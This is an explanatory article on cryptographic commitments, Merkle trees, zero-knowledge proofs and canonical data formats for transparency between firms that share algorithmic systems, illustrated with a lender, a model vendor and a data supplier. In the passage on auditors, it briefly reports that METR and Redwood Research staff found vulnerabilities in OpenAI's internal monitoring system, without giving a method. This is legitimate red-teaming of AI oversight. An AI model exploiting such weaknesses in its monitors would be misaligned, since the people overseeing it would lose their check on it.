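# Cryptographic commitments for transparency between organisations that share algorithmic systems

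## What commitments are and why organisations use them

A cryptographic commitment is a short value, typically a few dozen bytes, that fixes a file without revealing it. The file might be a dataset, a report or the weights of a machine-learning model (the numbers set in training). Its owner computes the value and sends it to someone else or publishes it. If the owner later reveals the file, anyone with the value can check that the two match exactly. The idea goes back to work by Manuel Blum, Adi Shamir and other cryptographers around 1980. A classic use is flipping a coin at a distance. One player commits to heads or tails, the other flips the coin and reports the result, and the first player then reveals the call. Organisations that buy, supply or audit algorithmic systems can also use commitments, because they have to rely on statements about things the other side will not show them.

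### Supply chains and the accountability horizon

Few organisations build an algorithmic system alone. One firm gathers the data, another trains the model, a third rents out the computers, and the firm whose name the public sees may have done none of this. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, define an algorithmic supply chain as one in which several actors, linked by flows of data, contribute to the production, deployment, use and functionality of a system. Even a home thermostat can depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers owned by others.

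These chains are large, and outsiders know little about them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, traced from 36 big model providers using more than 13,000 public documents. These documents are news, press releases and company blogs, so they leave out private deals, through which a bank would normally buy a scoring model.

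The firms inside a chain do not see much more. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing about who passes data to whom. Even within the horizon, providers often do not know what their customers use a system for, and customers usually have no access to the model and often lack information about how the provider specified, trained and tested it.

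Cobbe and colleagues conclude from this that a proper risk assessment needs knowledge of both production and use, and that in many cases nobody in the supply chain has both. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some demographic groups, every application built on it inherits the problem, and the firms downstream may notice only when something behaves oddly. Open models are of limited help because a firm can publish a model's weights while keeping the filters, instructions and software around the model closed, as Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. The companies in the chain, and what each one does, can also change quite quickly, as Cobbe notes in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023).

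The points above are arguments rather than measurements, but figures from British finance fit them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. Only 24% of the firms said they understood those third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire and the answers were self-reported, so the percentages are rough, though a firm has little reason to exaggerate its ignorance to its regulator.

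*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why so little information about risks passes between firms. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when several firms' components are used together. Commitments can remedy only the first of these, secrecy, because a vendor cannot commit to a warning about a risk it has not recognised.

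### A lender, a vendor and a data supplier

For example, a lender might want to buy a credit-scoring model from a vendor that trained it on repayment records from a data supplier.

The lender will have to defend its refusals to customers and to a regulator. It wants to know whether the model predicts default among people like its applicants and whether it treats some groups worse than others. It also wants to be sure the model scoring applicants in June is the one it tested in March. It will not send the vendor its applicants' files, because they contain personal data and would show a competitor which borrowers the lender finds profitable.

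The vendor will not hand over the weights, since a copy of the weights is a copy of the product. It also worries that the supplier's records may not be genuine repayment histories, and that the lender may use the scores to screen tenants as well as for loans, the agreed purpose.

The data supplier sells the same records many times, so one leak could end the business. It wants to know that the vendor trained only on records that the supplier licensed and has not since withdrawn. The lender is two steps away from the supplier, has no contract with it, and may not know its name.

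The traditional solution is to hire an auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement and examines everything. This can work well, but the auditor sees the weights on one particular day, and the lender still needs a way to know that the vendor ran only those weights afterwards.

### Hashes and commitments

Commitments usually start with a hash function, which turns a string of bits of any length into one of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, likens the output to a fingerprint of the file. A good hash function is one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. It is also collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

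SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, they begin 185f8db3. A weights file of several hundred gigabytes also comes out as 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a value that looks unrelated to the old one. (Collisions must exist, since there are far more possible files than outputs. The security lies in the difficulty of finding one.)

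A bare hash pins a file down, but it does not always hide it, because anyone who can guess the content can hash the guess and compare. A commitment therefore mixes in secret random bits, known as a salt. The usual notation is

com = Commit(m; r)

where m is the message, r is the salt and com is the commitment. In a simple version, Commit joins r and m end to end and hashes the result. To open the commitment, the committer reveals m and r, and anyone can redo the computation and see whether it gives com. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require two properties of such a scheme:

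- **Hiding:** com leaks nothing about m.
- **Binding:** nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

Hiding protects the committer, and binding protects everyone else.

Suppose the invented lender will buy the model only if the vendor's tests show that at least 85% of its predictions are correct. If the vendor knew this pass mark, it might stop testing at the first result that met it. If the lender kept the mark secret, it could raise it after the tests to haggle over the price. So the two firms proceed as follows.

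1. The lender writes m = "85%", draws 256 random bits as r, computes com and sends com to the vendor.
2. The vendor, which can read nothing from com, reports its result: 87%.
3. The lender opens the commitment by sending "85%" and r.
4. The vendor hashes the two together, gets com, and knows that the mark was 85% all along.

To claim a mark of 90% instead, the lender would have needed a collision, meaning a second salt that gives the same com when joined to "90%". The salt also hid the mark from the vendor, who could otherwise have hashed every whole percentage from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and seen which one matched.

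No scheme can make both properties hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so at least one always depends on a limit to what anyone can compute. If only one message fits a given com, such an opponent can try every message with every salt until one matches, and so learn the content. If several messages fit, a committer with the same power can find a second one and switch to it.

Commitments are useful to a firm even without further machinery. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a provider that publishes a commitment to its training data and later opens it to a regulator alone. With a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, a firm can open one record out of millions instead of the whole file. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a firm in the middle of a chain may not know to whom it will have to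 account, and so does not know what to keep. Commitments ease this problem because the firm can commit to its records now, store them with their salts, and decide later who may see them.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Opening a commitment still discloses its contents, though, and the vendor never wants to show its weights to a customer. Balan and colleagues highlight two situations where this matters. In the first, a firm pays a contractor to train a model and wants to know that the contractor used the agreed data and procedure. In the second, a firm can reach a model only through an online interface and cannot easily tell whether the provider has swapped in a version that is cheaper to run. In both cases the customer wants to know something about a hidden file but doesn't need the file itself.

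NIST describes a zero-knowledge proof as a way to prove that a mathematical statement is true without revealing information that may have helped in finding that out. An example in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, involves a mortgage applicant whose employer digitally signs a payslip. The applicant gives the bank an encrypted copy and proves, without revealing the salary, that the encrypted number carries the employer's signature and is larger than ten thousand euros.

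The party that holds the secret is the prover and the party that checks is the verifier. Balan and colleagues give three properties that the exchange between them must have:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. (In practice this allows for a chance of error too small to matter, and often assumes that the prover's computing power has limits.)
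- **Zero knowledge:** the record of the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Work on models needs a stronger form of soundness than this. Balan and colleagues show why with SHA-256. There are 2^257 possible inputs of 257 bits and only 2^256 outputs, so two of those inputs must share an output. Anyone can prove that such a pair exists without knowing one. Similarly, countless strings of bits hash to any given com, so some accurate model almost certainly fits the vendor's commitment, even if nobody has ever seen it. The lender needs proof that the vendor has such a model. Luck and colleagues therefore ask for "knowledge soundness", which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover must possess the secret that makes the statement true.

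The proof, in turn, needs the commitment. Suppose the vendor proves only that it knows some weights that score 85% on the lender's test. That may be perfectly true of a model that the vendor keeps for passing tests and never sells. The statement has to name a particular model without showing it, and com does that job. Write h for the weights, S for the labelled examples in the test, and f for the exact yes-or-no test, which cryptographers call a predicate. The vendor then proves:

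"I know h and r such that com = Commit(h; r) and f(h, S) = 1."

Everyone can see com, S and f, but only the vendor can see h and r. Luck and colleagues use a fuller version with a second commitment, to the training data, so that the predicate can cover the data too.

Their example is an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company commits to the model and proves to an auditor that the committed model is accurate. Each customer can then ask for a proof that the decision on their claim came from the model behind the same commitment. The auditor and the customer don't need to meet, and neither sees the model. If the company switches to another model, it can no longer produce these proofs.

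### Fixed does not mean true

A commitment establishes that somebody fixed a particular piece of information, but not that the information is true, complete or of good quality.

The hypothetical data supplier could make up 50,000 borrowers who always repay, and its commitment to that file would be as hiding and binding as a commitment to real records. It could also commit to genuine records but leave out a recession year without saying so. The vendor could commit to a model that guesses at random. Balan and colleagues warn of training on manipulated, biased or erroneous data, and a commitment to such data binds the organisation to it, including its errors.

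Zero-knowledge proofs only partly close the gap. The supplier could use one to prove that between 3% and 8% of its committed records carry the label "default", but not that those people actually defaulted, because the proof covers only what is in the file. The mortgage example works because an employer, who knows the salary, signed the payslip. If the employer lied, the proof would still verify even though the income was false.

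A true statement can also mislead. Luck and colleagues built models that passed an audit on one set of test data but did badly on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography was sound, but the claim it certified was too narrow. Sound proofs about separate components also do not guarantee a sound system. Cobbe and colleagues caution that statistical guarantees may fail once systems are combined.

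A supplier also has to be willing to commit. Big providers often offer non-negotiable contracts, and a small lender has little bargaining power.

Binding does stop a liar from changing their story later. Suppose the data supplier did invent those borrowers, and a former employee gives a regulator the file and its salt. If the vendor has kept the commitment and can show that the supplier sent it, the supplier cannot claim that it sold the vendor different data.

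## Deciding what to claim and whether a commitment can support it

Before any firm seals a file, the two sides have to agree on a claim that a computer can check. "The model is fair" is too vague. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Federal Reserve's demand for "sufficient" reserves, which a bank cannot prove it has met until someone defines "sufficient".

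### From a wish to a predicate

Of the invented lender's two wishes for the model, good predictions and equal treatment of groups, the first is easier to pin down. Let the audit set S hold n people whose outcomes are known. Write x_i for person i's file, y_i for what happened (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and h(x_i) for the model's decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse). The error rate is the share of decisions that turned out wrong:

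err(h, S) = (number of people for whom h(x_i) ≠ y_i) / n

If the lender accepts at most 15% errors, the predicate f(h, S) equals 1 when err(h, S) ≤ 0.15, and 0 otherwise.

Fairness is harder because it has several formulas. Suppose the model produces these results on an audit set of 2,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 675 | 600 |
| Defaulted | 325 | 400 |
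| Approved, among those who repaid | 594 | 528 |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | 26 | 32 |
| All approvals | 620 | 560 |

Demographic parity asks whether the model approves the same share of each group. The demographic parity difference is

DPD = |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| = |620/1,000 − 560/1,000| = 0.06

This model passes with a limit of 0.10 but fails with one of 0.05. Both predicates are exact, and mathematics cannot determine which one the lender should choose.

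A second measure, equalised odds, is met when the model approves the same share of good payers in each group and the same share of defaulters. The model approves 88% of good payers in both groups (594 of 675 and 528 of 600) and 8% of defaulters in both (26 of 325 and 32 of 400), so the gap by this measure is zero. The error rate is also acceptable, at 211 wrong decisions in 2,000, or about 10.6%.

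The two measures disagree for a simple reason. If a model approves a share t of good payers and a share u of defaulters in both groups, then

DPD = |t − u| × |repayment rate in A − repayment rate in B| = 0.80 × 0.075 = 0.06

Whenever the groups repay at different rates, a model that satisfies equalised odds can reach a parity difference of zero only if it approves defaulters as often as good payers, which makes it useless. The vendor could therefore honestly prove that its model is fair by one definition even though it fails the other.

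The measures also require different data. Demographic parity requires only decisions and group membership. Error rates and equalised odds require outcomes, which a lender doesn't have for people it refused, and equalised odds also requires group membership. Bamberger and colleagues note that American law bars lenders from using certain categories of information in their decisions, and warn that a lender that stops collecting such information may lose the data it needs to check for unequal effects.

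The predicate has to specify the cut-off and the audit set, both of which are easy to overlook. A credit model usually produces a score, and the lender picks the cut-off above which it approves a loan. A different cut-off would give a different gap. The gap also depends on the audit set, and a gap of 0.06 among 2,000 people is an estimate subject to sampling error.

Bamberger and colleagues see a benefit in this effort because it exposes hidden decisions. Their example is the Forensic Statistical Tool, software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA evidence. A regulator approved the tool without defining exactly what it was approving, so it was unclear whether a bug fix required new approval. Employees of the medical examiner's office apparently decided this themselves. If the regulator had been required to commit to a precise description of the approved software, it would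 have had to decide how much the software could change without new approval.

### What each claim needs and what it gives away

Claims differ a lot in how much evidence they need, and a firm should not pay for a proof where a hash will do.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the verifier learns besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "We had this file on 1 March" | A hash or commitment with a reliable date | That a file exists; its content only if the owner opens it |
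| "Between 3% and 8% of these records are defaults" | A commitment to the dataset and a proof about its content | Often a bound on the size of the dataset |
| "The model makes at most 15% errors on S" | A commitment to the weights and a proof about the model's behaviour | Usually the model's architecture |
| "These weights came from training on that dataset" | Commitments to both and a proof of training | The architecture, the training procedure and often the number of training examples |

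The first row is enough for many disputes. For example, if the invented supplier and vendor later disagree about which version of the records was handed over, a dated hash of the delivery settles the question.

The zero-knowledge proofs in the last two rows reveal more than their name suggests. A proof hides the inputs to a computation, but the verifier has to know what the computation is. For a neural network, that normally means knowing the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a limitation of its system, ZkAudit. A customer who knows the architecture of a credit model may learn how many facts about each borrower go into it, but not what the model does with them.

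ZkAudit covers the last three rows. The trainer commits to each training example separately and posts the commitments, so anyone can count them. It then proves that the final weights came from training on those examples. After that, a customer or rights holder can send any function F of the data and weights, and the trainer returns the result with a proof that it ran F on the committed files. The trainer can refuse, because F could be a function that outputs all the training data. ZkAudit does not protect against training examples that somebody has tampered with.

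Bamberger and colleagues warn that the parties must consider what all the checks reveal together and make sure that every check refers to the same commitment. Suppose the supplier will prove whether its default rate is above or below any figure a customer names. By halving the possible range with each question, the customer can find the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten questions. The parties should therefore agree on which questions can be asked, and how many, before the first proof.

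### Why "this work was not in the training data" is hard

Rights holders usually want assurance that something is absent. The invented supplier also wants this kind of assurance: that the vendor did not train on borrower records the supplier has withdrawn.

The trainer can easily show that a record is present by opening that one record. Showing that a record is absent is harder because the claim covers every record. The trainer can still prove that no committed record exactly matches the one the supplier names, but this does not rule out near-copies. Two records that differ only in writing the same date as "14 March 2021" and "14/03/2021" have unrelated hashes.

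Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call membership of a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept". They discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI in which an American court allowed data owners to inspect training data. An inspector without technical training might search only for matching strings of words and miss misspellings, paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages word for word, although the training data contained none of the word sequences such a search would look for. A model's ability to recite a text is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the text was in its training data. They conclude that cryptographic methods may mostly suit data that can be written in only one way, such as metadata and timestamps.

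Credit records are close to that. The supplier and the vendor can agree on one format for dates, names and amounts, and convert every record to it before computing hashes. This handles differences of format but not a record altered on purpose, and novels have no comparable standard format.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues replace the question "is it identical?" with "is it similar?". A program φ turns each item into a list of numbers, called features, that come out close together for similar items. For a rights holder's work w, the trainer proves that

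distance(φ(x_i), φ(w)) > τ for every training item x_i

They tried this on 1,020 flower photographs, at a total cost of $108. The test shows that such a proof is possible, but its usefulness depends on φ and τ. If τ is small, the proof misses paraphrases and cropped photographs, and if it is large, two people who photographed the same kind of flower will look like copyists. Bamberger and colleagues similarly suggest proving that an algorithm is new by showing that it differs enough from a list of known ones. An expert may disagree with the list or the measure of difference, but both are explicit and can be challenged.

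A proof of training can also miss the rights holder's work if the model was trained on it earlier. ZkAudit lets training start from random weights or from a public model that somebody else has already trained. In the second case, a valid proof would cover only the later training. Anyone claiming that the work was not used has to account for the starting weights too, or say openly that the claim does not cover them.

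### Disclosures that miss their purpose

The exactness problem is part of Shen and colleagues' wider criticism of laws that require developers to disclose training data. They describe three fallacies, which they call gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes firms disclose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. People can't use a summary to check whether a developer used their personal details, because they need to be able to look up those details. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to provide such a lookup. The summary also isn't enough to judge whether the data represent the population, which takes a large random sample or the whole dataset.

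The enforcement gap is the gap between requiring a disclosure and checking that it is true. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for AI. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI developers have an extra reason to be vague, since an honest list of training data may lead to a copyright suit that costs far more than the penalty for a poor summary.

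Even a useful and true disclosure may change nothing, which is the impact gap. After American food makers had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because firms were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Most of this evidence is by analogy from food, home loans and privacy notices, because laws on AI training data are too new to have much of a record.

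Commitments and proofs help most with enforcement, because a firm cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement about its committed data. They help with specification only because somebody has to write the test down, and it may still be the wrong test. They do nothing for impact; if no other vendor will sell to the lender, it will probably buy the model even after learning that the approval gap is 0.06.

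### When checking a claim exposes a secret

Bamberger and colleagues make the general case for proofs in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. They describe a "verification dilemma", in which someone must either expose sensitive information to prove a fact or lose an opportunity because they cannot prove it. The group includes legal scholars and cryptographers, among them Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs in 1985.

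Their opening example is a lawsuit from 2018. TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns, gave program code, client information and contracts to an investment firm called GHP under a confidentiality agreement while the two discussed a possible deal. TargetSmart alleged in its complaint that GHP represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to that competitor. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this familiar problem as a paradox, in which a buyer will not pay for information without seeing it but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

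The usual legal remedy, the confidentiality agreement, works only after a leak has done its damage. The injured firm must find out about the leak, prove that the other side did not arrive at the same idea independently, and put a figure on the loss. It generally cannot sue a third party who received the secret. Even a recipient that honours the agreement still knows what it was shown.

Bamberger and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps:

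1. The parties agree on a "base document", such as a commitment, that fixes the hidden data.
2. They agree on a program that reads the data and outputs "ok" if the data pass every check.
3. The owner proves that the program outputs "ok" on the data that the base document fixes.

The method is easiest to apply to facts already stored in a structured database, such as the number of customers or the length of contracts. TargetSmart could have proved its client numbers and margins, but it is less clear how much the method would have helped it show an investor that its code was good. The investor would have to define "good", and might not be able to until it had inspected the code.

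They acknowledge several limits. The parties still need an audit, existing records or the threat of punishment for perjury to ensure that the committed data are the right data. An early commitment also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. People who see only the result "ok" miss what they might have discovered by chance while reading the whole file. And if secrecy becomes easy, firms may keep things secret that they would otherwise have readily shown.

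The article suggests asking four questions before using a proof. Is there any value in keeping the information hidden once the property has been verified? If disclosure is the current practice, what accidental discoveries would be lost? Is the proof worth its complexity, and who should bear the burden? Does the need for an exact test force a new policy choice and, if so, how should the parties make it? The article uses only hypothetical cases, so it shows that such proofs could fit legal disputes, but not that courts or negotiators would accept them.

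### Other ways to establish the same claims

The simplest alternative is to disclose everything. If a trainer publishes its data, weights and random seed, anyone can repeat the training and compare the results, and can later ask questions that nobody has thought of yet. This is better than any proof when there is nothing to protect, as with a model built on public statistics, but the invented vendor and supplier cannot do it.

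The parties can instead let a trusted auditor inspect the systems, and AI developers took steps toward this in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the autumn, METR published external reviews of two sections of Anthropic's own risk report. It also published an independent assessment of how much AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic in October 2026.

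An auditor can find things that nobody wrote into a predicate. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. One cannot prove in zero knowledge that a system has no vulnerabilities that a clever person could find in three weeks.

The public, however, has to trust the auditor. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues object that auditors who understand machine learning and can guard trade secrets are scarce and expensive, and that the two sides often have no auditor they both trust. Their most thorough audit, of a small film recommender, cost $8,456, which they compare with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American company. The comparison is hardly fair, since a financial audit examines a whole company and their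 proof covers only one question about one model.

Secure enclaves are much faster than full proofs. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which can sign a statement of which program it ran. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite slowdowns of 1.05 to 2.13 times for image models in enclaves. In their own tests, a full proof for a tiny tabular model took tens of thousands of times as long as running the model. These figures come from different models and machines, so they support only a rough comparison. With an enclave, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, and a single hardware flaw can expose secrets and allow false results. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that proofs also require trust, in the cryptography and in the link between the commitment and the real model. They favour full proofs when an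 auditor checks particular decisions after the fact and may want to check the evidence again months later.

Joint computation, or secure multiparty computation, suits cases in which several parties have secrets. Suppose three lenders with fraud losses of 5, 8 and 11 million want to know the total without revealing their own figures. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others out:

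| | To lender 1 | To lender 2 | To lender 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 12 | −9 | 2 | 5 |
| Lender 2 | −4 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Lender 3 | 3 | 20 | −12 | 11 |
| Column total | 11 | 18 | −5 | 24 |

Each lender announces only its column total, and the three totals add up to 24. Real systems draw the parts from a fixed range and let the sums wrap around, so that a part reveals nothing. With more rounds of messages, the same approach can run a whole model. But if two of the lenders pool what they know, they can work out the third one's loss from the total alone. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that the parties must be online at the same time and may exchange gigabytes for a single prediction. Protecting against participants who cheat adds more overhead. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image network this way could take 5 petabytes of traffic,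 or about $450,000 in network fees.

The invented lender wants to test the model on its own applicants' records without showing them to the vendor. An ordinary proof does not allow this, because the vendor has to see S to run the model on it and prove the error rate. Joint computation lets them run the test without the vendor revealing its model or the lender revealing its records. If both have committed to these inputs beforehand, they can add a check that neither was swapped. Alternatively, an auditor or an enclave could hold both the model and the records, or the lender could test on records it is willing to show the vendor. For a single purchase, this last option is probably the cheapest, provided those records resemble the people who will apply.

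## Sealing data and model weights

Once the two sides have agreed on a claim, the owner of the data or model has to fix the exact bytes that the claim is about. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the file. The owner copies the data out of any live database into a read-only snapshot.
2. Convert the snapshot to a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing the content, so that everyone with the same content gets the same bytes.
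3. Draw a salt of 256 random bits.
4. Hash the salt and the canonical file together to get com.
5. Store the opening (the canonical file and the salt), with a note of the hash function and the rules for the canonical form.

Hashing is quick. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, less than the 34 seconds it took to save. The second and fifth steps need more care.

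### One content, many files

Date formats are not the only harmless differences that change a hash. Suppose the invented data supplier has two records, each with an account number and a balance:

| Version of the file | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1001,250.50 | 1002,80.00 |
| Rows in a different order | 1002,80.00 | 1001,250.50 |
| Final zeros dropped | 1001,250.5 | 1002,80 |
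| Columns swapped | 250.50,1001 | 80.00,1002 |

All four versions hold the same facts, but their hashes are unrelated. Opening and saving the file in a spreadsheet program can drop the zeros. Even files that look identical on screen can differ, because Windows programs often end each line with two bytes where Linux programs use one. If the vendor checks a re-saved copy against com, the check fails, and neither firm can tell from the hash whether somebody changed a balance or the software only dropped a zero.

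*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON, a common text format for structured data. The form removes spaces between elements, sorts field names and allows only one way to write each number, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It keeps the order of items in a list, so the firms still have to agree on an order for the rows, such as ascending account number. It also leaves accented letters unchanged. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two versions of a borrower's name would give different hashes. Whole numbers are reliable only up to about 9 quadrillion, so an 18-digit account number should be stored as text.

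Research archives use a similar tool, Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*. It is a hash of a table's normalised values, so the same table saved in the statistics programs SPSS and Stata has the same fingerprint. According to Dataverse's *UNF Version 6*, a draft specification, reordering the rows changes the fingerprint but reordering the columns does not. The program R always stores times with a time zone and Stata stores them without one, so moving a table that contains times from one to the other changes its fingerprint.

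This fingerprint is fine for catching accidents but would make a poor commitment. By default it rounds numbers to seven significant digits, so account numbers stored as the numbers 12345678 and 12345682 get the same fingerprint, and a dishonest supplier could swap one for the other. It ignores everything after the first 128 characters of a text field, and it has no salt. It also keeps only 128 of the hash's 256 bits, and finding two inputs that share a 128-bit hash takes about 2^64 attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

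A canonical form should discard only differences that both sides consider meaningless. The simplest arrangement is for the supplier to convert the data once and deliver the canonical file. Both firms keep that file unchanged and work from copies. They should also record what the hash covers. DDI Alliance's *DataFingerprintType*, part of a metadata standard, has a flag for this, with one setting for the data in any format and another for the file in its current format.

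Photographs have no comparable canonical form. Balan and colleagues describe how C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of media, handles this with two kinds of binding. A "hard binding" is a hash, which no longer matches after any edit or change of format. A "soft binding" is a watermark or a fingerprint of the visible content, which can still identify the picture after such changes but cannot show that it is unaltered.

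### Guessing and salts

Suppose the supplier publishes a plain hash of each borrower's birth date and five-digit postcode, believing that the hash hides them. A century has about 36,525 dates, and there are at most 100,000 such postcodes, so the number of possible inputs is

36,525 × 100,000 = 3,652,500,000

At 10 million hashes a second, a laptop would try every possible input in about six minutes. A gaming graphics card, which can compute billions a second, would need a few seconds. The attacker needs to do this only once to identify everybody in the file, because the same input always gives the same hash.

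With a 256-bit salt, the attacker also has to guess the salt, which has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible values for each combination of date and postcode. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every salt on a single combination would take more than 10^51 years.

The salt has to stay secret, and each record needs its own. If the supplier used one salt for the whole file, opening one borrower's record would reveal it, and anyone could then run the six-minute search on all the others. (Websites also use salts when they store passwords, but they usually keep them next to the hashes. This forces an attacker to work on each password separately but doesn't make a weak password hard to guess.)

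### A tree over a million records

To be able to open single records later, the supplier can build a Merkle tree. Suppose the invented supplier has 1,048,576 records, which is 2^20. Let H be SHA-256 and let ‖ mean joining end to end. The supplier first hashes each record with its own salt:

leaf_i = H(0 ‖ r_i ‖ record_i)

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs again:

parent = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

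Hashing in pairs reduces the 1,048,576 leaves to 524,288 parents, then to 262,144, and after 20 rounds to a single 32-byte value called the root. The supplier sends out only the root. The 0 or 1 at the front of each hash input stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

To open one record, the supplier sends the record, its salt and 20 hashes, one from each level of the tree. The verifier computes the leaf, hashes it with the first of the 20, hashes the result with the second, and so on. If the last result equals the root, the record was in the file. The 20 hashes take 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and a file twice as large would need one more hash.

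The first of those 20 hashes is the neighbouring borrower's leaf. Without salts, the supplier would expose a second borrower's data to guessing every time it opened a record.

When a record changes, the supplier has to recompute only the hashes on the path from that record to the root, as Gan and Ghodsi note. Here that means 21 hashes instead of about 2.1 million. The changed file gets a new root, and the old root still commits the supplier to the earlier version.

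A sorted tree can also help show that a record is absent. If the leaves are in order of account number, the supplier can show that account 5005 is missing by opening two adjacent leaves, 5001 and 5009. But this discloses two unrelated borrowers, and it works only if the whole tree is in order, which the supplier has to prove separately.

Gan and Ghodsi also use a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual records. The sum does not depend on the records' order, and the supplier can add a month's new records or subtract a withdrawn one without rehashing the rest. But the sum cannot replace a tree for opening single records, because anyone can compute a remainder that makes any record fit the total.

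### Commitments for use inside proofs

A zero-knowledge proof about committed weights must also show that the weights match the commitment. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues explain that in ZkAudit, the trainer hashes the weights again inside the proof. These proofs work on a circuit, which is a computation rewritten as arithmetic constraints, or equations between large whole numbers. A hash that takes a moment to compute on a laptop can require a lot of computation to prove as a circuit.

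SHA-256 shuffles single bits, and each bit needs its own equations, called constraints. In one common type of circuit, hashing a 64-byte block needs about 27,000 constraints. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, only adds and multiplies large numbers, and needs about 240 constraints for roughly the same amount of data. If the vendor's model has a million weights of 4 bytes each, hashing it inside a proof takes about 1.7 billion constraints with SHA-256 and about 15 million with Poseidon.

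Poseidon is much slower than SHA-256 outside circuits. It also dates from 2019, so cryptographers have had 18 fewer years to look for weaknesses in it. A vendor may want to publish a SHA-256 commitment for general records and a Poseidon commitment for proofs. It then has to prove once that both commit to the same weights. Otherwise, it could commit to one model for the lender's files and a different one for passing tests.

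Pedersen commitments, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991, use algebra instead of a hash:

com = g^m × h^r

The message m and the salt r are numbers, and g and h are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly find the x for which h = g^x. Hiding is unconditional, because for every possible m there is some r that gives the same com. Binding depends on nobody knowing x. A small example shows why. Take arithmetic modulo 23 with g = 2, h = 8 and therefore x = 3. For m = 5 and r = 4,

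com = 2^5 × 8^4 = 18 (mod 23)

A committer who knows that x = 3 can work out that m = 8 and r = 3 also give 18, and can then open the commitment to either value of m. Groups used in practice have about 2^256 elements, and the parties can derive h by hashing a public phrase so that nobody can choose x.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. The supplier could commit to the number of defaults in each region and later open only the national total, by revealing the sum of the salts.

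A polynomial commitment treats a list of numbers as a polynomial. The weights 3, 1 and 2 become p(X) = 3 + X + 2X². The vendor can then prove the value of p at any point without revealing the weights. For example, p(5) = 58, and this is true exactly when X − 5 divides p(X) − 58 without remainder. It does, since

2X² + X − 55 = (X − 5)(2X + 11)

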